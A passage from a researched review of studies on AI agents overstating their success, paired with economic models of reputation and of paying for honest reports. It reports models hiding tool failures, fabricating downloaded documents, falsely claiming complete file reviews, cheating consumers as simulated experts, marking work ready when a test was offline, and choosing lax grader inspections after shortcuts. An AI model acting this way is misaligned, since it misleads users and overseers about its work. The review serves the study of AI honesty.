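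*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) studies a market closer to professional advice, in which GPT-5.1 played both experts and consumers. Each consumer was equally likely to have a big or a small problem, and only the experts could tell which. An expensive treatment cured both, while a cheap one cured only the small problem. An expert could under-treat a consumer by using the cheap treatment on a big problem, or overcharge by billing for the expensive treatment after providing the cheap one.

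In each market, four experts and four consumers interacted for 16 rounds. In half of the markets, consumers could recognise individual experts and so remember how each had treated them, but they didn't see how experts had treated anyone else. Erlei and Meub ran 15 markets for each version and compared the results with a 2011 experiment on people by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter. The table shows how often experts cheated, first without reputation and then with it.

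| Experts | Under-treatment | Overcharging |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73% → 64% | 79% → 62% |
| GPT-5.1 with no stated goal | 100% → 87% | 62% → 100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to maximise its own payoff | 100% → 100% | 99% → 95% |
| GPT-5.1 told to care only about fairness | 2% → 5% | 4% → 21% |
| GPT-5.1 told to maximise the total payoff | 6% → 3% | 7% → 7% |

Reputation reduced both kinds of cheating among people but had no consistent effect on the models. Overcharging by experts with no stated goal rose greatly with reputation, but this rise is hard to interpret. Erlei and Meub also recorded what these experts intended to charge every consumer, including those who went elsewhere, and by that measure overcharging was slightly less common with reputation.

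When experts had no stated goal, reputation raised consumers' average earnings from 1.61 to 2.87 per round. When experts maximised their own payoff, it lowered them from 2.50 to 0.87, less than the 1.60 consumers could have earned by never buying anything.

Reputation failed to restrain the experts mainly because consumers chose them by price and kept returning to those who had cheated them. The expensive treatment always worked, so consumers could tell from an unsolved problem that the expert had under-treated them. An expert who always uses the cheap treatment solves only half of all problems. Each solution was worth 10 to a consumer, so visiting such an expert was worthwhile only at a price of 3.40 or less, but with reputation, consumers paid self-interested experts 4.11 on average.

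Standard theory also predicts cheating here, because everyone knew which round was last. An expert had no reason to be honest in that round, and therefore none in the round before it, and so on back to the first. But people in the 2011 experiment also knew which round was last, and they still cheated less when consumers could recognise them.

The experts' instructions had a much larger effect than reputation. GPT-5.1 cheated on nearly every big problem when it had no stated goal, but on very few when the prompt told it to care about fairness or the total payoff. Experts who maximised the total payoff set their prices so low that they lost money, so a business probably wouldn't give its agent that instruction.

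## How much AI systems overclaim in ordinary work

The prompts in those markets gave the models something to gain by cheating. Someone who asks an AI agent to fix a program or review documents usually says nothing about fees or future jobs, but the agent may still overstate what it achieved. It may not know how well it did. Training may have given it a habit of sounding successful. Or it may care how someone will judge its work and word its report accordingly. Only the last of these resembles a career concern, and only if the judgement affects what happens to the agent later.

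Each of these explanations implies different behaviour. An agent that wrongly believes it can do a job should act on that belief, for example by accepting work it will fail at. An agent with a habit of sounding successful will do so even when it has seen evidence that it failed and nothing depends on the report. An agent that cares about being judged should become more honest when it learns that someone will check.

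### Ability before a task

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chances on 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them. The newest were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at telling the tasks they could do from the ones they couldn't.

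In a second experiment, the researchers offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, and the model could decline any of them. Each accepted contract paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could do half of them. A model that accepted everything would earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only the tasks it could do would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. They ran 512 sequences. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour as its failures accumulated, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half of the contracts by the fifth one, and its profits rose.

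The models' decisions were roughly consistent with their stated confidence. This is good evidence of poor self-knowledge, because a model that knew its real chances and exaggerated them to impress someone would state a high figure and then decline the contract, but these models often accepted contracts they went on to fail, losing $1 each time. They also had no obvious reason to exaggerate, since nobody else was deciding whether to give them the work.

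The evidence is weaker for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which became much more selective while its stated confidence fell only a little. Barkan and colleagues attribute this to risk aversion. But a model that acted on a lower estimate than the one it stated would behave the same way, and the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

Working through a task often didn't reduce the models' overconfidence. In a third experiment, ten models worked on 499 larger software problems and estimated their chances of success after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model at the tasks, became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned at length before answering gave no better estimates than the others.

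*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared two small models with GLM-5.2, a much stronger one, on tasks that an agent does by typing commands into a computer. The models estimated their chances of success from the task description alone. The table shows their success rates on a single attempt and the approximate rates they predicted, for an easier set of 100 tasks and a harder set of 89.

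| | Easier tasks: succeeded | Predicted | Harder tasks: succeeded | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 62% | 77% |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 32% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 22% | 63% |

GLM-5.2 was the least overconfident of the three models, but on the easier tasks this was mainly because it succeeded more often. All three predicted similar success rates. Tmax-9B is a version of Qwen3.5-9B with further training on this kind of work. That training narrowed the gap between predicted and actual success on the easier tasks, mostly by raising the success rate by 13 points. Its predictions fell by only about 3 points.

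The most encouraging result in Barkan and colleagues' first experiment was that more capable Claude models were steadily less overconfident. Part of that improvement could have come from solving more tasks rather than judging them better. But better judgment probably contributed too, because the more capable Claude models also seemed better at telling which tasks they could do. The Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

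Small models also have trouble recognising success. Suvarna and colleagues gave each model 32 of Qwen3.5-9B's attempts at each task and asked it to pick one that had worked. On the easier tasks, a random pick would have been right 42% of the time and a perfect judge's pick 85%. Qwen3.5-9B was right 54% of the time and GLM-5.2 was right 65%. On one of the harder tasks, Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 18% chance of success and solved the task once in 32 attempts, but it then judged 31 of those attempts to be successful.

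Barkan and colleagues had no human comparison for their programming tasks, so these results don't show that AI systems estimate their own abilities less accurately than people do. They cite work by Cash and colleagues in which language models' confidence was typically at least as accurate as people's on trivia and on interpreting drawings.

### Success after a task

An agent that has finished a job has much more information to judge it by, but that doesn't seem to help much. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 100 software problems that typically required changes to several files. One agent wrote a solution, and a second agent running on the same model reviewed it and estimated the probability that it worked. The reviewer could read the code but couldn't run the tests.

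| | Actual success | Predicted after an ordinary review | Predicted after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | About 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | About 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | About 47% |

The reviewers could hardly tell good solutions from bad ones. Given one solution that worked and one that didn't, GPT-5.2-Codex would rate the working one higher about 58% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 55%, and Gemini 3 Pro 51%, compared with 50% for guessing. Exaggeration alone doesn't explain this, because a reviewer that knew which solutions worked and added 30 points to every estimate would still put them in the right order. Gemini 3 Pro's result is harder to interpret because it gave nearly every solution a score close to 100%, which would hide any knowledge it had.

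Telling the reviewers to look for bugs made all three less overconfident. In one case, a reviewer gave a plausible-looking one-line fix an 85% chance of working, though it had failed. A reviewer told to look for bugs found that another part of the program would discard the result, and put the chance at 25%.

It isn't clear that looking for bugs usually gave the reviewers better information. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by 11 points for solutions that worked and 12 points for those that didn't, so the estimates were lower but no better at separating the two. Anyone with a record of its past estimates could have corrected them more accurately with a simple statistical adjustment. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro lowered their estimates more for the failures, as they should, but with 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

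Reputation can't easily explain these results, because the reviewer was a separate agent judging finished work and had no stake in the verdict. Evidence that reviewers favoured their own model's work is mixed. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own model's solutions 23 points higher than others, but Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT-5.2-Codex's solutions 19 points higher than its own. Every combination of reviewer and author was overconfident.

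Claude Opus 4.5 could also be too pessimistic. A reviewer looking at its work put the chance of success at 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% halfway through and 17% three quarters of the way through. The last estimate was ten points below the actual success rate. The falling confidence didn't help identify failures, because it fell at least as far on the tasks that eventually succeeded. The Claude Sonnet models in Barkan and colleagues' experiment became more confident as they went, but they were judging their own progress, on different problems. A model's confidence seems to depend heavily on how and when someone asks for it.

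### Reports of unfinished work

An agent that says it read a file it never opened is harder to excuse than one that gives a wrong estimate, because the estimate may be an honest mistake.

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) draws on research into how subordinates in organisations hide failures from their bosses to protect their image. The researchers gave 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 200 tasks with an obstacle, such as a broken tool or a missing file. GPT-5 judged an agent honest if it mentioned the problem or gave the real source of its answer.

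| What went wrong | Agents that hid it, average of 11 models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent couldn't open the file | 63% | 63% |
| The file didn't contain the answer | 76% | 75% |
| The agent couldn't open the file, but a similar one was nearby | 54% | 43% |
| The agent had no tool for downloading the document | 72% | 73% |
| The document it had to download didn't exist | 61% | 0% |

In tasks with a similar file nearby, the figures count agents that answered from that file without saying so. In 45% of cases where the document didn't exist, agents wrote a fake one and presented it as the download.

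Poor self-knowledge can't explain much of this. In one task, an agent searched a file for the dose of a drug, recorded that it had found none, and then gave a specific dose with a plausible justification. Guo and colleagues also tested three of the worst models with an added instruction not to guess and to report any problems. GLM-4.5 then hid the problem in 30% of cases instead of 78%, and Kimi K2 in 50% instead of 83%. The models could evidently notice many of these failures when asked to.

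Some of the concealment may have come from following instructions. Many tasks required the answer in a fixed format, such as one choice from a list, which left no room to say that the file wouldn't open. Without that requirement, the share of hidden failures fell from 88% to 53% for GLM-4.5 and from 95% to 73% for Kimi K2. An employee protecting his image would hide the failure even if the form had room for comments.

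Guo and colleagues' explanation is that training rewards answers that look helpful and complete, and that agents treat error messages as minor glitches. They say this doesn't require any intent to deceive. GPT-5's results suggest that training against deception can have narrow effects. OpenAI had trained it specifically against deception, which Guo and colleagues think is the likely reason it was always honest about documents that didn't exist. It often still wrote a substitute, but it labelled it as one. When the document existed but GPT-5 couldn't download it, however, it didn't disclose the failure in 73% of cases. It may have found similar information elsewhere online and treated the failure as no longer relevant, but it didn't disclose that either.

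Agents can give false reports even when nothing stops them from finishing the work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 models reviews they could have completed, such as checking a company's software for security problems. All the files fitted within the amount of text each model could handle at once. In the prompt, the researchers asked the agent to explain what its review had covered, and they compared that explanation with a log of what it had read. They counted a file as read if the agent had seen a single distinctive line of it.

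Even by this lenient standard, agents read every file in only 32% of 1,140 reviews. In 20% of the other 774, they admitted that they had not read every file. The table shows what they did in those incomplete reviews.

| | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention it | Claimed to have read everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GLM-5.3 | 35% | 13% | 52% |
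| Grok 4.6 | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| All 12 models | 20% | 28% | 53% |

The researchers had planted serious faults in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read everything.

The differences between developers are hard to interpret because the GPT and Claude models each ran in their own developer's software. The three versions of GPT-5.6 misled the user in 90% to 96% of their incomplete reviews, and the three Claude models did so in 59% to 83%. Four models from other companies ran in Anthropic's software and had rates of 65% to 85%, so the software and its built-in instructions may account for some of Claude's advantage.

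An agent can make a false report in good faith if it hands part of a job to an assistant agent and believes that assistant's false claim to have finished. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic acknowledges this problem in the system card (the document a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks) for Claude Opus 5. But Opus 5 rarely seems to use assistants unless told to, and it still falsely claimed a full review 36 times in 100. It could have checked its claim against its own record of what it had opened.

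An agent may lose track during a long job and report without checking. It then claims more than its information supports, though it isn't lying. This looks more like a habit of writing reports that sound complete than a deliberate attempt to impress, but the experiment can't rule out a deliberate attempt because the researchers never varied how likely anyone was to check the reports.

AI developers know about overclaiming. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's 2026 system cards for its Claude 5 models measure false claims of completion, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the unwanted behaviours the company found in real programming work.

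Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 reports that programming agents had written for developers during real work and checked each against the record of what the agent had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them, or 37%. The share of individual claims that were false would be lower, since a report was counted even if it had only one bad claim.

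In a separate classification of 339 false or unsupported claims that agents had later admitted, about 69% overstated how well the task had gone. In a typical case, an agent changed a program so that it would create some missing database tables, and told the user that the tables would now exist. But the new code threw away every instruction it was supposed to carry out, and the user got the same errors as before. The agent had done the work it reported, but it had assumed that its change would succeed and stated the assumption as a fact. Poor self-knowledge explains that mistake fairly well, though a habit of sounding successful may explain why the agent didn't say it was unsure.

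Some inaccurate reports understate what the agent did. *MCAIR* (2026), a paper on detecting false completion reports, also defines the case in which an agent finishes a task but doesn't claim to have done so. Counts of false claims of success leave out these cases, so the studies of finished work reports provide little evidence of how common they are.

### Admitting a mistake

Yang and colleagues took all 339 claims from conversations they had chosen because a user challenged the agent and it then admitted the problem, so the number doesn't show how often agents admit their mistakes. The admissions are also not very impressive, because by then the user often had evidence that something was wrong. The manager in Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut's model would also admit a mistake at that point, because there would be nothing left to hide.

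More direct evidence comes from asking agents what they did. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, an analysis of models that had broken the rules during its tests. When researchers asked the models what they had done, the models didn't consistently acknowledge it, and they described their actions as wrong less than half of the time. Even when they described the action accurately, they often presented it as allowed.

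This resembles a manager defending a bad project, but AISI allows that the models may have misunderstood the rules. A model that describes exactly what it did and calls it acceptable isn't hiding much. To show that concern for reputation was the reason, researchers would need to compare models that expected an admission to harm them with models that didn't.

### Telling the explanations apart

Changing one thing at a time can separate the explanations. In 2026, researchers asked DeepSeek v4 Pro to make a program draw charts in under 150 milliseconds without changing how they looked. The model was to mark the work as ready if it succeeded and undo its changes if it didn't. It was also informed that the automatic test that would normally catch a false claim was out of service.

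In one run, the model met the time limit by changing the charts' colours. It noted in its written reasoning that the test wouldn't catch this, and marked the work as ready. The researchers then replayed that decision many times. When they added a message saying that the test was running again, the false claims stopped. A message saying that the test was still out of service had little effect, so the model was responding to the risk of exposure and not just to a reminder that tests exist. Ignorance or simple habit wouldn't explain this. But cheating like this was rare, occurring in only 2 of 77 runs.

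In another run, the computer was overloaded and the timings were erratic, though none was below 150 milliseconds. The model added up some partial measurements, decided that the program would probably be fast enough on a quieter machine, and marked the work as ready. This time, a message that the test was running again made the model more likely to mark the work as ready. It did so in 76% of replays without the message and 96% with it, often reasoning that the test would settle the matter. A model trying to avoid exposure wouldn't do that, so this one seems to have convinced itself that it had succeeded.

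So the same model can make the same false claim on the same job for different reasons, and counting false claims doesn't show which reason applied. In that second run, the model also reported speeds it had never measured, with no sign in its reasoning that it planned to mislead anyone. One would expect this from a trained habit, although a model's written reasoning doesn't always include everything that influenced its answer.

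The clearest evidence of concern for the judge comes from gpt-oss-120b, the model that played the agent in the Confidence Game. Researchers gave it a programming job with a safety check that was hard to satisfy, and it often found a way around the check. When they asked whether the work was complete and correct, it recognised in its private reasoning that the work wasn't in 92% of cases, but disclosed this in its answer in only 33%. When they let it choose how thoroughly a grader would inspect its work, it almost always chose the inspection that would miss the shortcut if it had taken one, and always chose the more thorough inspection if it had done the job properly. Neither poor self-knowledge nor a habit of sounding successful can explain why it picked the weaker inspection after taking a shortcut.

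None of this shows that models overclaim to get future work. A model could overclaim just to pass the current inspection, without regard for its reputation afterwards. In the versions of the programming job that threatened a penalty, the grader would only cancel the work and make the model redo it. Training could also have taught these models to behave differently when someone was checking, without giving them any view about their own prospects. The other studies in this section show that overclaiming is common, but they didn't vary how a good or bad report would affect the agent later.

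A proper test would give an agent ordinary work and vary only whether its record determines its future assignments. Arghal and colleagues came closest, but they told the model to maximise its fees, so the comparison still needs to be run without that instruction.

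## Ways to make honest reports pay

When an honest report would hurt an adviser's reputation, a client can pay her to compensate. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that the right payments restore full honesty even when evidence comes in degrees, a case in which concern for reputation alone almost always prevents it.

### Paying for the report

Suppose the client takes reports at face value. Let V_m(m | m) be the rate at which an adviser whose signal is m would gain expected reputation by raising her report slightly above the truth. The payment for a report, R(m), has to cancel that gain, so its slope must be

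R′(m) = −V_m(m | m).

(The published formula appears without the minus sign, which would double the temptation instead of removing it.)

In the earlier example with a prior of 50%, an adviser with a signal of 0.8 wanted to report about 0.41. Suppose that being certainly able is worth $100,000 more to her than being certainly ordinary. The formula then gives a payment of

R(m) = −$12,500 × ln(1 − 0.16m²).

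She receives nothing for reporting no evidence, about $1,350 for a report of 0.8, and about $2,180 for the strongest possible report. She now does best by reporting exactly what she saw, and the client pays about $700 per report on average.

This schedule pays the adviser more for strong claims whether or not they come true. It works only because she already worries that a failed strong claim will hurt her reputation, and the client has to know how much she worries. If she cared half as much as he supposed, she would claim the maximum of 1 when her signal was 0.8. Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that payments could cost less if they also depended on the outcome.

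### Paying for failure

Many organisations care less about the wording of a report than about which projects their advisers put forward. In *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice*, Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich (2025) consider an adviser who recommends either a risky project or a safe alternative to an organisation that has promised to follow her advice. She doesn't know her own ability, and outsiders judge it by how her risky projects turn out. Like Holmstrom's manager, she is too cautious, though here she has a small direct stake in the results, which stops her from rejecting every risky project.

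In the paper's numerical example, scaled to dollars, a project gains the organisation $1 million if it succeeds and loses it $1 million if it fails, so the organisation wants every project with more than a 50% chance of success. The adviser herself gains or loses $40,000 on the same outcome, and a perfect reputation is worth $100,000 to her. Her estimate of a project's chance of success is equally likely to fall anywhere between 25% and 75%. Left alone, she recommends only projects with at least a 52.5% chance.

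A bonus for success would make her bolder, but Lukyanov and colleagues prove that paying her when a project fails is cheaper. Suppose the organisation wants to lower her cutoff to 50.8%. Paying her about $2,740 for each success or $2,830 for each failure would be enough to sway her on a project right at the cutoff. But she is more confident about most of the projects she recommends, and 63% of them succeed. The success bonus would therefore cost an average of $1,720 per recommendation, mostly for recommendations she would have made anyway. Only 37% fail, so paying for failure would cost an average of $1,050, or 39% less. She would still lose far more than $2,830 when a project fails, so she would have no reason to recommend bad ones.

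The organisation should leave her a little too cautious. A project with a 50% chance of success only breaks even, so the organisation loses almost nothing if she rejects projects just above that level, while persuading her to recommend them would mean paying more for every failure. At the best cutoff of 50.8%, missed projects and payments together cost about $630 per decision, compared with $1,260 if the organisation did nothing. Both are small next to the $125,000 or so that her advice is worth on average, so career concerns do little damage in this example, though they would do more if she had a smaller stake in the results.

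A promise not to reduce her responsibilities after an approved project fails would have the same effect as a cash payment. So would a confidential internal review that blocks some bad projects, because outsiders couldn't distinguish a blocked project from one she never proposed. At the 50.8% cutoff, a confidential reviewer who caught about 5% of bad projects would remove the need for any payment. If outsiders could see the vetoes, the reviewer would have to catch about 7%. A stricter reviewer would make her too willing to propose projects.

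Lukyanov and colleagues do not test their result on real advisers, and they warn that it depends on the adviser not knowing her own ability. Chen found earlier that advisers who do know their ability may take too many risks, in which case paying for failure would make the problem worse.

### Choosing whom to keep

A client who can't write such contracts can still decide whom to hire. In *Evaluating Strategic Forecasters*, Deb, Pai and Said (2018) ask how a politician should choose an election forecaster when hiring is the only reward. The forecaster receives a series of private signals before the election and reports as they arrive. Good forecasters get more accurate signals, but every forecaster wants the job.

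Suppose a good forecaster's signals are right 80% of the time and an ordinary one's 60%. Half of all forecasters are good, and each sees five signals. If the politician could see the signals, she would hire anyone who had at least four right, which would be 74% of good forecasters and 34% of ordinary ones.

But the politician sees only reports, so this rule gives forecasters a reason to fake consistency. A forecaster can report one signal for each candidate, wait for the third signal, and then name the likelier winner in all three remaining reports. If that choice is right, he will have four correct reports, whatever the last two signals were. The rule was meant to test five signals but now tests one prediction based on three, and the politician hires 90% of good forecasters and 65% of ordinary ones.

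Deb and colleagues prove that, unless she is willing to hire at random, no rule beats asking for one prediction at the right time and hiring the forecaster if it comes true. The forecaster then has no reason to name anyone but the candidate he thinks more likely to win. In the example, the best time is after the fifth signal, when she would hire 94% of good forecasters and 68% of ordinary ones. Waiting longer would make the test worse because ordinary forecasters catch up. After 25 signals, good forecasters would be right almost always and ordinary ones 85% of the time. She doesn't need to promise to follow the rule, since a correct prediction makes it more likely that the forecaster is good and she has no reason to trust his other reports.

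To get honest reports, the politician hires twice as many ordinary forecasters as she would if she could see their signals, and she learns only who is more likely to win, not how much more likely. The proof also requires that the outcome have only two possible values.

Forecasters who compete for one job have another reason to misreport. The usual method is to hire the one with the best accuracy score, and *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) describes how this rewards reports that make a forecaster's score more variable, even if they make it worse on average. Suppose two forecasters both believe that an event has a 70% chance. If both report 70%, they tie, and each has an even chance of being hired. If one reports 71% instead, she wins whenever the event happens, so her chance rises to 70%.

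Witkowski and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, design contests that remove this temptation and extend them to hiring. In a simple lottery between two forecasters, each one's chance of being hired is 50% plus half the difference between her rival's Brier penalty and her own. She maximises her chance by minimising her own expected penalty, so she reports what she believes. The drawback is that the result depends heavily on luck. If one forecaster's average penalty is 0.16 and the other's is 0.24, the better one wins only 54% of the time. If the client ran the lottery on 100 independent events and hired whoever won more often, the better forecaster would get the job about 79% of the time.

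Dismissal rules can also make agents avoid being tested. If an employer dismisses any adviser whose risky recommendation fails and keeps everyone who recommends the safe option, an adviser who wants only to keep her job will never recommend a risk. Aghion and Jackson (2016), in *Inducing Leaders to Take Risky Decisions*, find two kinds of rule that work well if the employer can commit to them in advance. He can give people permanent tenure after a probationary period, or he can dismiss poor performers and a random selection of those whose decisions revealed nothing about their competence.

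In the example, the employer would have to dismiss half of the advisers who recommended the safe option. Advisers would then recommend the risky one whenever its chance of success was above 50%, but he would lose many good advisers who had done nothing wrong. Tenure avoids that loss, but it means keeping some people he may later find to be incompetent.

Without commitment, incentives are poor because an employer has little reason to dismiss someone he has learned nothing about, so leaders can keep their jobs by playing safe. Aghion and Jackson find that the results can be worse than replacing the leader every period, since a leader who is certain to go has no job to protect. Term limits help for a similar reason. Dutta and Yanni (2017), in *On Inducing Agents with Term Limits to Take Appropriate Risk*, find that a two-period limit helps the employer considerably.

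### What the evaluator looks at

An evaluator can also change an agent's incentives by choosing what to observe. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, distinguishes observing the consequences of an agent's action from observing the action itself. When the evaluator sees the action, the agent may ignore her own evidence and do what people expect an able agent to do.

A fund manager, for example, must choose between a famous share and an obscure one. The famous share has a 70% chance of being the better investment. An able manager always sees which is better, while an ordinary one gets evidence that is right 60% of the time. Half of all managers are able, and no manager knows which kind she is. If a manager's evidence favours the obscure share, that share has a 63% chance of being better, so she should buy it. Managers who always follow their evidence choose correctly 80% of the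 time.

Now suppose the client sees the manager's trades but not their results. If managers followed their evidence, able ones would buy the famous share 70% of the time and ordinary ones 54%. Buying it would therefore raise her reputation to 56%, and buying the obscure share would lower it to 39%. So she always buys the famous share. She is right only 70% of the time, and the client learns nothing about her ability from her trades. In Prat's terms, this harms both discipline (the quality of the decision) and sorting (the evaluator's ability to tell good agents from bad ones).

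If the client instead sees only whether she chose correctly, her reputation rises to 62.5% when she is right and falls to zero when she is wrong, so she follows her evidence. This works even if he rarely learns the result, provided he never sees the trade. If he does see it, he has to learn the result in at least 51% of cases to keep her honest. Prat shows more generally that information about actions and information about results complement each other, so watching what agents do is safer when the evaluator also sees the results. Prat suggests that this could help to explain why mutual funds have outperformed pension funds, but that is weak support for the theory because the two kinds of fund differ in other ways.

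*Costly transparency*, by Fox and Van Weelden, shows that letting evaluators see the consequences of a decision can also hurt when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose an engineer thinks a bridge has a 20% chance of being unsafe. Closing a safe bridge does 1 unit of harm and leaving an unsafe one open does 10, so she should close it, for an expected harm of 0.8 instead of 2. But if people will judge her by whether she was right about the bridge, she will declare it safe, because it probably is.

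The client in that case would do better to ask whether her decision was reasonable given what anyone could have known. This is a practical form of difficulty validation, which Lukyanov and colleagues mention as a substitute for paying for failure. Before anyone knows the outcome, an organisation could have independent reviewers record whether a decision was defensible. The reviewers would need enough expertise to know what a competent adviser could have found out.

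AI developers can run difficulty checks more easily, because they can plant tasks they know to be impossible. Suppose a quarter of the tasks an agent fails to finish are planted. The agent gets 0 points for admitting failure and 1 point for falsely claiming success on a real task, since that claim goes unnoticed. Admitting failure is then the better choice only if the penalty for a false claim on a planted task is more than 3 points. Planted tasks use computing time on useless work, and what the agent learns from them may not carry over to other kinds of failure, just as GPT-5's honesty about missing documents didn't extend to failed downloads.

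### Separating the report from the assignment

An agent has less reason to overclaim if its report doesn't determine whether it gets the work. Lovén and colleagues, who described the conflict between calibration and permission to act, propose two ways to separate the report from the decision to assign the work.

One option is for the developer to commit in advance to a rule for which tasks the agent may do alone, and to send the rest to a trusted delegate, such as a human or a stronger model. The agent reports its true confidence because some other mechanism blocks any departure from the rule. This assumes away the hardest part of the problem, since the enforcer has to recognise a false report and the agent still gains by making one. It also requires a delegate who can do the difficult tasks well.

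The other way is to have a critic make the reports. The critic is a separate system that estimates the agent's chance of success and earns a reward only for accuracy. Suppose a success is worth 1 and a failure is worth -4, so the overseer should approve only tasks with at least an 80% chance of success. Suppose also that the true chances are spread evenly between 50% and 100%. With an honest critic, he approves 40% of tasks and gains an average of 0.2 per task, taken over all tasks. If the agent makes its own reports and claims 80% for everything between 60% and 80%, as in the earlier example, the extra approvals lose him 0.2 per task on the same average, so he gains nothing overall.

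The critic has to know how likely the agent is to succeed. If its estimates were equally likely to be five points too high or five too low, the overseer would make the wrong decision on 10% of tasks. He would lose only about 6% of his gain, because those tasks are close to the threshold. But existing models make much larger errors. The reviewers that Kaddour and colleagues tested did so even though they had no stake in the work they judged. Separating the roles removes the motive to overclaim, but it doesn't give the critic better information.

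Another problem arises when a client uses forecasts to choose between options, because he then sees the outcome of only the option he chose. Suppose an adviser knows that project A has a 60% chance of success and project B has a 10% chance. The client will carry out whichever project she rates higher and deduct a Brier penalty for that forecast from her pay. If she is honest, he chooses A, and her expected penalty is 0.24. If she claims that A has only a 5% chance, he chooses B, which is much easier to forecast, and her expected penalty falls to 0.09.

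Chen and co-authors showed in 2014 that a client can remove this incentive by choosing at random and correcting the scores, a result that Lovén and colleagues summarise. The client could commit to choosing the higher-rated project 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time. He then divides the penalty on the chosen project's forecast by the probability of choosing that project. He chooses the lower-rated project only one time in 20, but multiplies its penalty by 20 when he does, so on average that penalty counts in full. The adviser's expected penalty is now the sum of the penalties on both forecasts, whichever project she rates higher, and honest reports minimise it at 0.33.

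The random choice sometimes makes the client carry out the worse project, which here lowers his chance of success from 60% to 57.5%. The adviser also takes on more risk. If he tries B and it succeeds, her honest forecast of 10% brings a penalty of 0.81/0.05, or 16.2. Making the random choice rarer would raise the client's chance of success but would increase the largest penalties further.

The correction works only if the adviser doesn't care which project the client picks. An AI agent that gains from getting a task would still have an incentive to raise its chance of selection from 5% to 95%, and Lovén and colleagues note that an overseer can't adjust a reward that comes from the task itself. Random assignment would still help the user in the Confidence Game, who never saw how an agent performed on tasks it had called difficult. If she delegated a few of those at random, she could check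 whether low reports were accurate too.

### Training models to report honestly

A developer can change what a model learns to say as well as what others do with its reports. Damani and colleagues, in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ask a model for an answer and a confidence level. They give it 1 point for a correct answer and subtract the Brier penalty on its confidence. If the model's chance of being right is p and it reports r, its expected reward is

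p² − (r − p)².

The model does best to report its true confidence, p. Its reward is then p², so it also does best to give the answer most likely to be right. This second incentive matters because, if the reward were for calibration alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer with no chance of being right and reporting 0% confidence.

*Rewarding Doubt* (2025), by Stangel, Bani-Harouni and colleagues, uses a logarithmic score instead, which penalises confident mistakes without limit. Adding a point for correct answers wouldn't remove the incentive to give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. That answer would score 0, while a model that reported 50% confidence in an answer with a 50% chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average. A developer who uses this score therefore has to train the model's answers in some other way.

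Both papers report better calibration, including on kinds of questions the training didn't cover, and Damani and colleagues found no loss of accuracy. This is encouraging evidence that a better reward can change a model's behavior. But neither experiment rewarded the model with more work or freedom for sounding confident, so they don't show whether the training would still work under that incentive.

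Testing only for calibration leaves more room for manipulation than rewarding a proper score. In *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, Jain and Perchet (2024) work out how much an expert can gain while passing a calibration test. The expert can blend different forecasts, like the system that reported 82.5% for every task, but can't overstate the chances of success on average. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a 90% chance of success, the other half have a 60% chance, and approval requires 80%. The agent can report 80% for all of the easier tasks and half of the harder ones, and so get approval for 75% of its tasks instead of 50%. A Brier score would detect some of this manipulation, since the average penalty rises from 0.165 for honest reports to 0.18 for the blended ones.

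OpenAI has tried rewarding honesty separately from performance. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar, Chen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-5 to answer as usual and then, on request, write a confession describing whether it had followed its instructions. The reward for the confession depended only on its honesty, and the confession did not affect the reward for the answer, so a model that had cheated to get a better score could admit it without losing any reward.

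OpenAI reported that in tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That is a share of all cases, not of violations. If the model had broken its instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it would have hidden 22% of its violations. OpenAI also found that training made confessions only modestly more honest. The model often confessed without training, which suggests that much of the effect comes from asking for a separate report.

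Confessions don't stop the misbehaviour, and a developer may find it hard to keep them free of consequences. If the developer uses them to decide which model to release, it will favour models that confess less, whether they behave better or hide more. That choice would reward concealment even if each model's training still rewarded honest confessions. The developer could avoid this by basing the choice on other evidence, but it would then have to ignore some of what it had learned from the confessions.

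### Penalties and deposits in agent markets

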